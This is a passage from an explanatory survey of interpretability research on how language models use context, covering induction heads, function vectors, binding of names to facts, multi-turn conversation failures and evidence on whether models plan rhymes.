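If the system adds "Fenwick" to the text, the induction head then finds position 3 and raises the logit of "hates". The system can repeat a long passage this way, one token at a time.

A bigram model would continue "Biscuit" with whatever word followed it most often in the corpus, perhaps "recipe" or "tin". A programmer could write a few lines of code to do the same job as the induction head, but the transformer learns the method in training.

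To identify induction heads, Olsson and colleagues gave models a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. A head qualified if, during the second copy, it attended to the token that had followed the current one in the first copy and raised that token's logit. Because the tokens were random, the models couldn't rely on common phrases.

They then followed 34 transformers through training, measuring how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The difference in average penalty rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed about the same. (A difference of 0.4 is like multiplying the probability of the correct token by 1.5.) Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed little of this increase, as you'd expect if the mechanism needs two heads in different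 layers.

The timing could have been a coincidence, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the network to let each key include information from the previous token, which made the previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models now improved too, and deeper models improved earlier in training. In small attention-only models, they removed heads and found that almost all of the improvement came from induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models, so the evidence for large models was only correlational. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex but based on the same principle.

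Repeating earlier patterns can also cause mistakes. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Once a model had induction heads, it became worse at predicting "Potter" there because it predicted "Dursley" again.

### Learning a task from examples

Copying alone can't complete "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", because "small" isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer from the examples that the task is to give the opposite. Some attention heads output a vector, called a function vector, that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

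Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found function-vector heads with this procedure:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts that contain ten examples of the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

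They then compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average output over many tasks. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced the models' accuracy on new tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest 2% of function-vector heads kept working.

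Earlier research had credited induction heads with this ability, partly because some heads score fairly high on both measures, so removing "induction heads" had also removed heads that were providing function vectors. Researchers had also used "in-context learning" to mean two different things. Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts later tokens than earlier ones, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly measured accuracy on tasks with ten examples. When Yin and Steinhardt repeated the older measurement on their models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as the models got larger.

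The two types of head may be related. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue abstract patterns instead of repeating particular words. For example, "cat dog cat" and "sun moon sun" share the pattern A B A, so "tea cup" should continue with "tea". The output of these heads can be regarded as a function vector, which is another link between the two types.

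More recent experiments have found that induction heads still matter for some purposes. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, found that removing them impaired models' recall of a list in order more than removing random heads did. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of removing heads at each position in a context of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. By the later positions, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, both in a model that had gained layers during training and in one that ran some of its layers twice.

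ELIZA and MYCIN couldn't learn a task from examples. Someone would have had to add a rule for opposites and a list of word pairs. An n-gram model would look up what followed "big →" in its corpus, and the examples would affect its answer only if the corpus contained them in the same order.

### Learning statistics from the prompt

A head that matches the last two tokens, instead of one, can collect the counts for a trigram model of the prompt. If "my dog" appears five times in a conversation, the head can read the word that followed each time.

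*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied this with artificial languages. Each language had 4 to 18 symbols and its own randomly generated rules about which symbols could follow which. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one language. The test languages were not in the training data, so a model could learn them only from the prompt.

The researchers compared the transformer's predictions with those of other methods by calculating the total variation distance between two probability distributions P and Q:

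distance = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose one method gives three symbols the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.3.

For a transformer with 12 layers, the average distances were:

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
| A small neural network that received only n-gram frequencies from the prompt | 0.16 |
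| A trigram model of the prompt, with back-off | 0.21 |
| An algorithm that tries to reconstruct the language's rules | 0.31 |
| The language's true probabilities | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to those of n-gram models than to the truth. A two-layer transformer was closest to a bigram model, at a distance of 0.20, and slightly further from a trigram model, at 0.25. These distances cover only the first 100 symbols of each prompt, where little of the language has appeared, and the transformers had trained on just 2,500 examples.

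Akyürek and colleagues examined the attention weights of an eight-layer transformer to check whether it was counting n-grams. Heads in layers 2 and 3 attended to the previous symbol. A head in layer 5 attended to the symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two, so after "nh" it attended to whatever had followed "nh" before. A trigram count would require this arrangement. The researchers also added ready-made heads of this kind to other language models, which lowered their perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%. This suggests that counts from the context are useful outside artificial languages, but the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary models rely on them.

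Exact matches for a long history are rare, even within a prompt. N-gram models deal with this through smoothing and back-off, and D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that a two-layer transformer can do something similar. Its second layer also uses partial matches. If every matching token counts equally, an earlier position gets a weight of

e^(β × number of matching tokens)

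With a history of two tokens and β = 1, a position gets a weight of 7.4 if both tokens match, 2.7 if one does and 1 if neither does. With β = 5, a full match has 148 times the weight of a half match, so the head gives almost no weight to anything else. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from random Markov chains and found the attention patterns that their proof predicted. Where shorter histories contained useful information, the transformers did at least as well as standard counting methods.

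An ordinary n-gram model would fail on a new language because its counts come from a fixed corpus. A programmer could easily make it take its counts from the prompt instead. Akyürek and colleagues tested n-gram models that did this, but transformers with enough training predicted the artificial languages more accurately.

### Keeping track of who is who

A conversation often mentions several people, so a model has to select the right one. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, usually completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type.

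Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced most of this behavior to 26 attention heads. To do so, they patched one connection at a time and measured how much the model's preference for "Mary" changed. The main heads work like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and add the information that the name is a repeat.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads read this information and make later heads attend less to "John". (The S stands for "subject".)
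3. Name-mover heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Induction heads also help to detect the repeated name. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name-mover heads, other heads that normally contribute little took over the copying. Two more heads lower the score of the correct name, possibly to keep the model from being overconfident. The researchers report that their explanation failed the most demanding tests of completeness.

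A rule-based program could do the same by listing the names, deleting any that occur twice and printing the one that remains. An n-gram model could do it only if its corpus contained the same 13 tokens from "Mary" to the final "to". Neither this rule-based program nor the heads found so far depend on what "gave" means.

It is harder to remember which facts belong to which person. Researchers call this binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied it with lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". When asked what Tim loves, a model could find the answer in several ways:

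- By position: Tim is in the fourth pair, so it retrieves the food or drink in the fourth pair.
- By name: it retrieves whatever the text links to "Tim".
- By pointer: an earlier layer has already located "tea", and a later layer retrieves it from that location.

To separate these possibilities, the researchers used a second prompt, in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. This prompt asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at its last token into the run on the first prompt. Each way of finding the answer now predicts a different word:

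| What the copied activation contains | Answer on the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The position "second pair" | jam |
| The name "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |

In experiments like this, all nine models tested, which had between 2 and 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of position, names and pointers. In lists of 20 groups, the models relied almost entirely on position to find the first and last groups. In the middle of the list, names and pointers became more important, and position alone explained only about 20% of the answers from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A formula that combined all three gave nearly the same probabilities as the model, with a similarity of 0.95 out of 1. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, which was worse than giving every group the same probability.

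Pointers are necessary because a transformer can't read ahead. When it processes "Tim", it hasn't reached "tea", so it can't store "tea" at the position of "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it has to find "tea", then use information stored there to get back to "Tim".

The questions in these experiments identified people by name or by what they liked, whereas the Biscuit conversation uses a pronoun. "Him" and "Biscuit" are different words, so an earlier layer would have to link them before a later one could look up what Biscuit hates. This is easy when "him" could refer to only one person or animal the user has mentioned. If the first message was "My dad collects watches and my dog Biscuit hates the rain", "him" could be either the dad or Biscuit, and the model would have to use other clues or ask. If the user had described 20 dogs, the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that the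 model might confuse a dog in the middle of the list with one of its neighbours.

A program that stored "Tim: tea" in a table would never make this mistake, no matter how long the table was, but someone would have to write rules to extract each entry from ordinary sentences.

### Combining the conversation with stored knowledge

Often, part of the answer isn't in the conversation. For example, the conversation may not include the fact that dogs can wear coats. In the best-studied case, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The prompt mentions neither Texas nor Austin, so both must come from the model's weights.

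The attribution graph contains two lines of computation that meet at the end. One goes from "Dallas" to "Texas", and the other from "capital" to a group of features that make the model output the name of some capital. Together, they activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues tested the two separately by suppressing features in Claude:

| Suppressed features | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
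|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" weakened, "say a capital" nearly unchanged | Capitals of other states |
| "Capital" or "say a capital" | "Texas" nearly unchanged when they suppressed "capital" | Not a capital, when they suppressed "say a capital" |

The state and the type of answer are therefore at least partly separate inside the network. This explains why the team could replace "Texas" with "California" and get "Sacramento", because the request for a capital was still active. The replacement also worked with places that aren't US states, although some needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into this computation.

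The graph's direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin" could come from the two cities often appearing together in the training text. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses this shortcut alongside the two-step route, but their experiments don't show how much each route normally contributes to the answer.

An expert system could answer the question by backward chaining. Its goal would be to find the capital, which requires knowing the state, so it would look up "Dallas is in Texas" and then "the capital of Texas is Austin". Its trace would list both steps. An n-gram model has no intermediate step. If its corpus contained the whole sentence, it could copy the next word. Otherwise it would have to back off to a shorter ending such as "Dallas is", which is more likely to be followed by "a" or "located" than by "Austin".

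A model could reach "coat" in the same way, using "dog" and "hates the rain" from the context and what it learned in training about how people keep dogs dry. This is a plausible extension of the Dallas case, but nobody has traced this prompt.

### Attention on the first token

Attention heads often give much of their weight to the first token of the context, even when it's only a marker for the start of the text. A standard head has to put its weight somewhere, even when nothing in the context is relevant. Researchers call a token that absorbs this spare weight an attention sink.

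D'Angelo and colleagues found that a sink can also improve predictions. In their transformers, weight on the start token works like smoothing, because it adds the same small amount to the count of every possible next symbol. Suppose there are four symbols and the start token has as much weight as two matches, or half a match for each symbol. The head is predicting what comes after "ab":

| Earlier occurrences of "ab" | Weight on the start token | Probability of "c" |
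|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.25 |
| 3, all followed by "c" | 40% | 3.5 / 5 = 0.70 |
| 30, all followed by "c" | 6% | 30.5 / 32 = 0.95 |

With no evidence, the model gives each of the four symbols equal probability. As matches accumulate, the start token gets less of the attention weight, and the prediction depends more on the context. The transformers in this experiment were small and trained only on Markov chains, so attention sinks in large language models may have other functions as well. But a lot of weight on the first token does not by itself show that a model is ignoring the conversation.

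### Facts in the middle of a long text

Models tend to use information at the beginning and end of a long text more reliably than information in the middle, an effect called "lost in the middle". The binding experiments by Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest a reason. They put filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups in their lists. The mixture of position, names and pointers stayed much the same at first, but as they added more filler, retrieval by name became weaker and retrieval by position became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma 2 2B had almost no usable information about position for the first half of the list, except for the very first group.

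The model could still read every token, but it became worse at selecting the right one from many similar candidates, so a larger context window doesn't solve the problem on its own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues present this only as a possible explanation, and all nine of their models date from 2024. Current models can hold far more text, and their accuracy in the middle of it may be quite different.

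A database, by contrast, retrieves its ten-thousandth record as reliably as its first.

### Requests spread over several turns

Models also do worse when a user reveals a request bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one instruction, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then adds one piece of information per turn.

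Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and 8 melt, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours to have 60. If the user mentions the melting last, a model may already have answered 3 hours, based on 20 an hour. That answer stays in the context, and the model has to disregard it when the user adds the last fact.

Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Splitting the instruction into pieces and spreading them over several turns lowered scores by 39% on average. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so the rewording caused little of the loss. In the two models they tested with fewer pieces, two turns were enough to lower scores.

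Over ten runs of each conversation, the score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still do the task but did it much less consistently. They tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. Repeating all the earlier information in every user message helped a little, raising GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3. It scored 93.0 when given the complete instruction in one message.

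Those scores are now history, and newer models do better in some cases. Two of the same researchers contributed to *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), which tested other ways a conversation can develop. A user who wants a coat for Biscuit might add a detail ("he's a spaniel"), revise one ("make that $30, not $25") or switch to a related task ("now write the order"). The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.5 completed correctly when each kind of change happened twice:

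| Conversation | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Revised details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Switched tasks | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Adding details one at a time now lowers the score by only 3 points on school-level maths but still lowers it by 19 points on search. Switching tasks is harder for the model in maths and database queries. The software test had only 50 problems, so the difference between 90% and 86% is two problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern with all three kinds of change, falling from 98% to 82% on maths but only from 86% to 84% on software.

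Part of the problem is keeping track of what the user wants. When Tack and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to state the current request, it was right 98% of the time after two added details but only 82% after two switches. They also gave GPT-5.5 a correct summary of the current request at every turn for database queries with two switches. Its accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it reached when everything was in one message. The remaining difference suggests that outdated text can interfere even when the model has the correct information.

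The same loss appears in other settings, though it is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups, and GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first question to 59.0 for the next, but the follow-ups may have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Splitting a question over several turns changed which documents the search found, so some of the loss happened before the model began to write its answer.

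In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model's own earlier replies cause the trouble. They first repeated the experiment with split instructions on five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. (Neither they nor Tack and colleagues tested a Claude model.) Then they replaced every earlier reply in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

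Across nearly 3,000 conversations, scores rose by only 0.027 on average, but there were large changes in both directions. In tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call other software and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks, perhaps because earlier code was useful to build on. In a smaller test, repeating "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original gave almost exactly the same improvement, so a shorter context doesn't explain the benefit.

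Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 151 of them, replacing at least one reply improved the final score. Some of these improvements could be due to chance, since the models didn't always give the same answer when the researchers repeated a run. In a control experiment with Qwen3-14B, they compared each edited conversation with a fresh run that kept the original reply. The edit improved the result in 57 cases, made it worse in 35 and changed nothing in 127. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether replacing it would help, so software can't fix the problem just by deleting the oldest replies.

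## Planning a rhyme before writing the line

Copying a name or recalling a fact only requires information already in the conversation or the model's weights. Planning also requires a representation of a word that the model hasn't written yet. Researchers have mostly tested for planning with rhyming couplets, because they know in advance where the rhyme will come and what it should sound like.

### Forward and backward planning

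Suppose the first line of a couplet is "My dog Biscuit hates the rain", and the model continues, "He watches through the windowpane". Forward planning means the network represents "windowpane" early on, and this representation later causes the model to write the word. Backward planning means the representation also affects the words in between. The model writes "watches through the" because those words lead up to "windowpane".

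The model could instead improvise, looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line, but it might not find one that fits. If the line begins "He'd rather stay inside the", the obvious next word is "house", and hardly anything that rhymes with "rain" would make sense.

An improvising model still needs the sound of "rain", which its attention heads can copy from the first line at the last moment. Experiments that change this stored sound will therefore change the rhyme whether or not the model plans. Other experiments separate the two possibilities better:

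| Experiment | If the model improvises | If the model plans |
|---|---|---|
| Change the stored sound of "rain" to that of "snow" | The line rhymes with "snow" | The line rhymes with "snow" |
| Add a representation of "green" before the line begins | The last word stays much the same | The line leads up to "green" |
| Delete the first line and the last word, then let the model finish the second line | It writes any word that fits | It often writes a word that rhymes with "rain" |

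### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find improvisation, but their attribution graph pointed to the newline token, which marks the line break before the second line:

1. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for words with a similar sound.
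2. At the line break, these activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the "rabbit" features strengthen other features that make the model write "rabbit".

To test this in Claude itself, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at different tokens, one at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did it at the line break, so the "green" feature doesn't simply make Claude write "green" wherever they add it.

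The planned word also affected the rest of the line. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more likely. The line was about hunger, so it needed a comparison to end on "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote lines that led to "habit" without a comparison, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The same representation therefore influenced both the ending and the words before it, which is evidence of forward and backward planning in this couplet.

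Lindsey and colleagues then added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and the "rabbit" feature produced "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit", although neither word rhymes with "light". Some lines were more awkward, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". If the features had only made their words more likely immediately, "green" or "rabbit" should have appeared at the start of the line.

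The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. The team reported the token-by-token test for just one poem. The experiments are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, but they don't establish how often it does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, using a natural language autoencoder to describe the activation at the line break. The description mentioned a rabbit. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then added the resulting difference vector to the activation at the line break only. When the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became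 the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One completion was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

Steering worked only about half the time, and some completions made little sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had found the plan. In Opus 4.6, the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may not be accurate enough.

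This result makes it unlikely that Opus 4.6 ignores the line break when it completes this couplet. But this is only one couplet, and it has been online since March 2025, so it may have been in Opus 4.6's training data. If it was, "rabbit" could come partly from memorization.

### The rhyme word and the line break

Outside researchers can't examine Claude's activations, so they have looked for the same behavior in models that anyone can download. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the Plan?*, 2026) tested 23 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". For each pair of families, they made a steering vector from the average activations, scaled it by 1.5, and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line (called the rhyme word below) or the line break.

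Steering at the rhyme word changed the rhyme in every model. In most, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymed. For example, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues regard this as forward planning and conclude that it occurs even in models with a billion parameters. The experiment shows that all these models use what they have stored at the rhyme word. But an improvising model would use it too, as in the first row of the table above, so this result doesn't distinguish planning from improvising.

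The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own, so any information about the rhyme there must have come from earlier tokens. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what a probe can detect at the line break with what the model uses. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. A probe at the line break had to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line, on average eight tokens later. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets they did much better.

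Another test compared probes at the line break with probes at the first token of the second line. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, the probe at the line break was clearly better. The two should have done about equally well if the line break held only general information about the poem. Among the Gemma 3 models, the line-break probe's advantage in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the model with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 in the one with 27 billion.

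Ma and Rui then used activation patching to find out whether the models relied on this information. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied one token's activations in every layer from one run to the other and counted how often the second line then rhymed with the word that ended the first line in the source run. Each figure comes from 100 completions.

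| Model | New rhyme after patching the rhyme word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models they tested, only Gemma 3 27B relied heavily on the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed what happens there:

1. In the early layers, patching the rhyme word changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not.
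2. In layers 28 and 30, attention heads at the line break copy information from the rhyme word.
3. After about layer 30, patching the rhyme word has much less effect. Patching the line break has the most effect at layer 33, where it changes the rhyme in 63% of completions.

Ma and Rui traced most of this handoff to five attention heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30. Patching any one head had no measurable effect. In a stricter test, changing only the information that the five heads had received from the rhyme word produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the 63% produced by patching the whole activation at layer 33. Random sets of heads had no effect. These percentages are uncertain because they come from only five pairs of first lines, and the 63% could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. A separate steering experiment also showed the handoff in Gemma 3 27B,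 but no sign of it in Qwen3-32B or Llama 3.1 70B.

In Qwen and Llama, the probes again found information that hardly affected the output when researchers changed it. However, the patch left the rhyme word unchanged, so the models could still have used that. The line break might influence the choice of rhyme, but not strongly enough to override the rhyme word.

Even Gemma 3 27B doesn't depend on the line break alone. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. The model still planned well when only one was blocked, but not when both were. Its lines led up to their rhymes best when neither was blocked.

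A rhyme sound at the line break is also less specific than a planned word. "Light" and "night" rhyme, so a stored sound alone would not favour either word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer models towards one or the other at the line break. This changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Gemma 3 27B may therefore represent particular words to some extent, but steering has not controlled single words as strongly in either Gemma model as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

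### A false match in small models

The position of an intervention can easily mislead researchers, as an attempt to repeat Anthropic's token-by-token test shows. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B towards the word "around" in a four-line poem. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 at every position but one, where it jumped to 0.457. That jump looked like Anthropic's result.

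But the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, and the sensitive position was the last one. Steering there only made "around" more likely as the next word, which doesn't require a plan. In July 2026 Jacopin added a correction stating that the line break has no causal effect on the rhyme in these models.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) followed this up with four models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Randomly chosen features also tended to have their greatest effect at the last position. A strong effect at a single position is therefore weak evidence of planning unless that position comes well before the affected word, as it did in Claude.

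In a further test, the prompt ended at a line break, so Gemma 2 2B had to write the whole last line. Steering the model towards "around" at the line break made "around" the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about" in the line before. In Claude, the word added by steering usually came at the end of the line instead.

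These features were found by searching for ones that directly promote particular words, so the search might have missed a more abstract plan. Jacopin therefore also replaced the complete activation at the line break, in every layer, with the activation from a poem whose third line ended in a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a rate as low as 1.4%, so it rules out the possibility that the activation at the line break substantially controls the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B.

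The patching result doesn't show that the model had no information about the rhyme before the last moment, because the patch left the rhyme word unchanged, as in Ma and Rui's experiment. Steering at that word worked even in the smallest models that Maar and colleagues tested, so small models probably get the rhyme directly from that word.

### Do the words in between lead up to the rhyme?

The patching experiments checked only how the line ended, so they did not test backward planning. Maar and colleagues tested it by having models regenerate the last word of a second line without seeing the first line. For the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one second line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick". They then gave the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" to complete.

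Without the first line, the model no longer has "brick" to rhyme with. If it still writes words like "trick" unusually often, the words of the second line must make them more likely. In an invented example, 25% of the regenerated endings belong to the original rhyme family, while the other families average 3% each. That difference would suggest that the line had led up to its rhyme. In all 23 models, the original family came up more often than expected by chance.

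Subject matter could explain part of this. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about the night, and so is the line after it, which makes "light" a likely ending even without a plan. To test this, Maar and colleagues also regenerated endings for lines that the models had written with steering. The first line was unchanged, but the second line now led to the new rhyme nearly as often as normal lines led to theirs. Subject matter is therefore a less likely explanation, but it remains possible because a steering vector for "-ight" may also carry some of the meaning of "night" and "light".

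Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B from an "-ick" rhyme to an "-ain" rhyme, its top completion of "And stood for years, enduring" changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain". The model writes "sun and" before "rain", so the new rhyme affected at least two earlier words.

Two attention heads accounted for much of this. In four couplets, giving only these heads the outputs they had under steering recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next token. The heads attended to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line, but they usually made a significant difference only near the end. This is backward planning over the few words before the rhyme.

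Hanna and Ameisen found a similar emphasis on the end of the line in five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, or 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", it wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The attribution graphs suggested this process:

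1. The model begins the second line with little sign of a plan.
2. Partway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry become active.
3. These make attention heads look back to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound.
4. The copied sound makes "laid" more likely.

The researchers tested the features from step 2 by making them five times as strong near the start of the line. All but the smallest model then rhymed more than two words early. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features reduced the rate of correct rhymes on these couplets from 100% to less than 20%. A model that works this way mostly improvises, since it gets the rhyme sound only just before the rhyming word.

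Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which they count as forward planning. In the larger models, the words before the rhyme also changed more than they did with ordinary random sampling.

A changed line doesn't necessarily suit the new rhyme better, however. To check this, the researchers removed the last word from the original and the steered lines and had the models complete both:

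| Line to complete | Steering during completion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Towards the new rhyme | New rhyme about as often as for the steered line |
| Steered | Towards the new rhyme | New rhyme about as often as for the original line |
| Original | None | Original rhyme nearly 100% of the time |
| Steered | None | Original rhyme nearly 60% of the time |

The models produced the new rhyme no more often with the steered line than with the original, so the changed words hadn't made that rhyme any easier to reach. The drop from nearly 100% to 60% doesn't clearly show that the original lines suited their own rhymes better, because the researchers included only couplets that the models originally rhymed correctly, which inflates the higher figure.

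The larger models did show hints of planning over a few words. In a minority of couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen then strengthened such features in fragments of children's stories, where there was nothing to rhyme. In one fragment, a girl who saw a cat "and started to follow it" instead "saw a cat in the night". Even in the largest model, only about 10% of the results contained the intended word, made sense, and had new words leading up to the intended word.

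### One model, three conclusions

Qwen3-14B appears in all three of the larger studies of open models, and each reaches a different conclusion about it:

| Study | Result for Qwen3-14B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Steering changes the rhyme, and the second line favors its own rhyme more than chance | Forward and backward planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Steering changes the rhyme, but the new line doesn't favor the new rhyme | Forward planning, little backward planning |
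| Ma and Rui | Patching the rhyme word changes the rhyme in 63% of completions, and patching the line break in 7% | No causal planning site at the line break |

The studies all found that information at the end of the first line helps determine the rhyme. Their conclusions differ partly because they define planning differently. Maar and colleagues count a model as planning forward if it represents some property of the later word, such as its rhyme sound. By this definition, any model that stores the sound of the first line and uses it to rhyme is planning forward. Ma and Rui ask whether a particular position controls the rhyme. Qwen3-14B can meet the first standard but not the second, because it can get the sound from the first line's rhyme word without using the line break.

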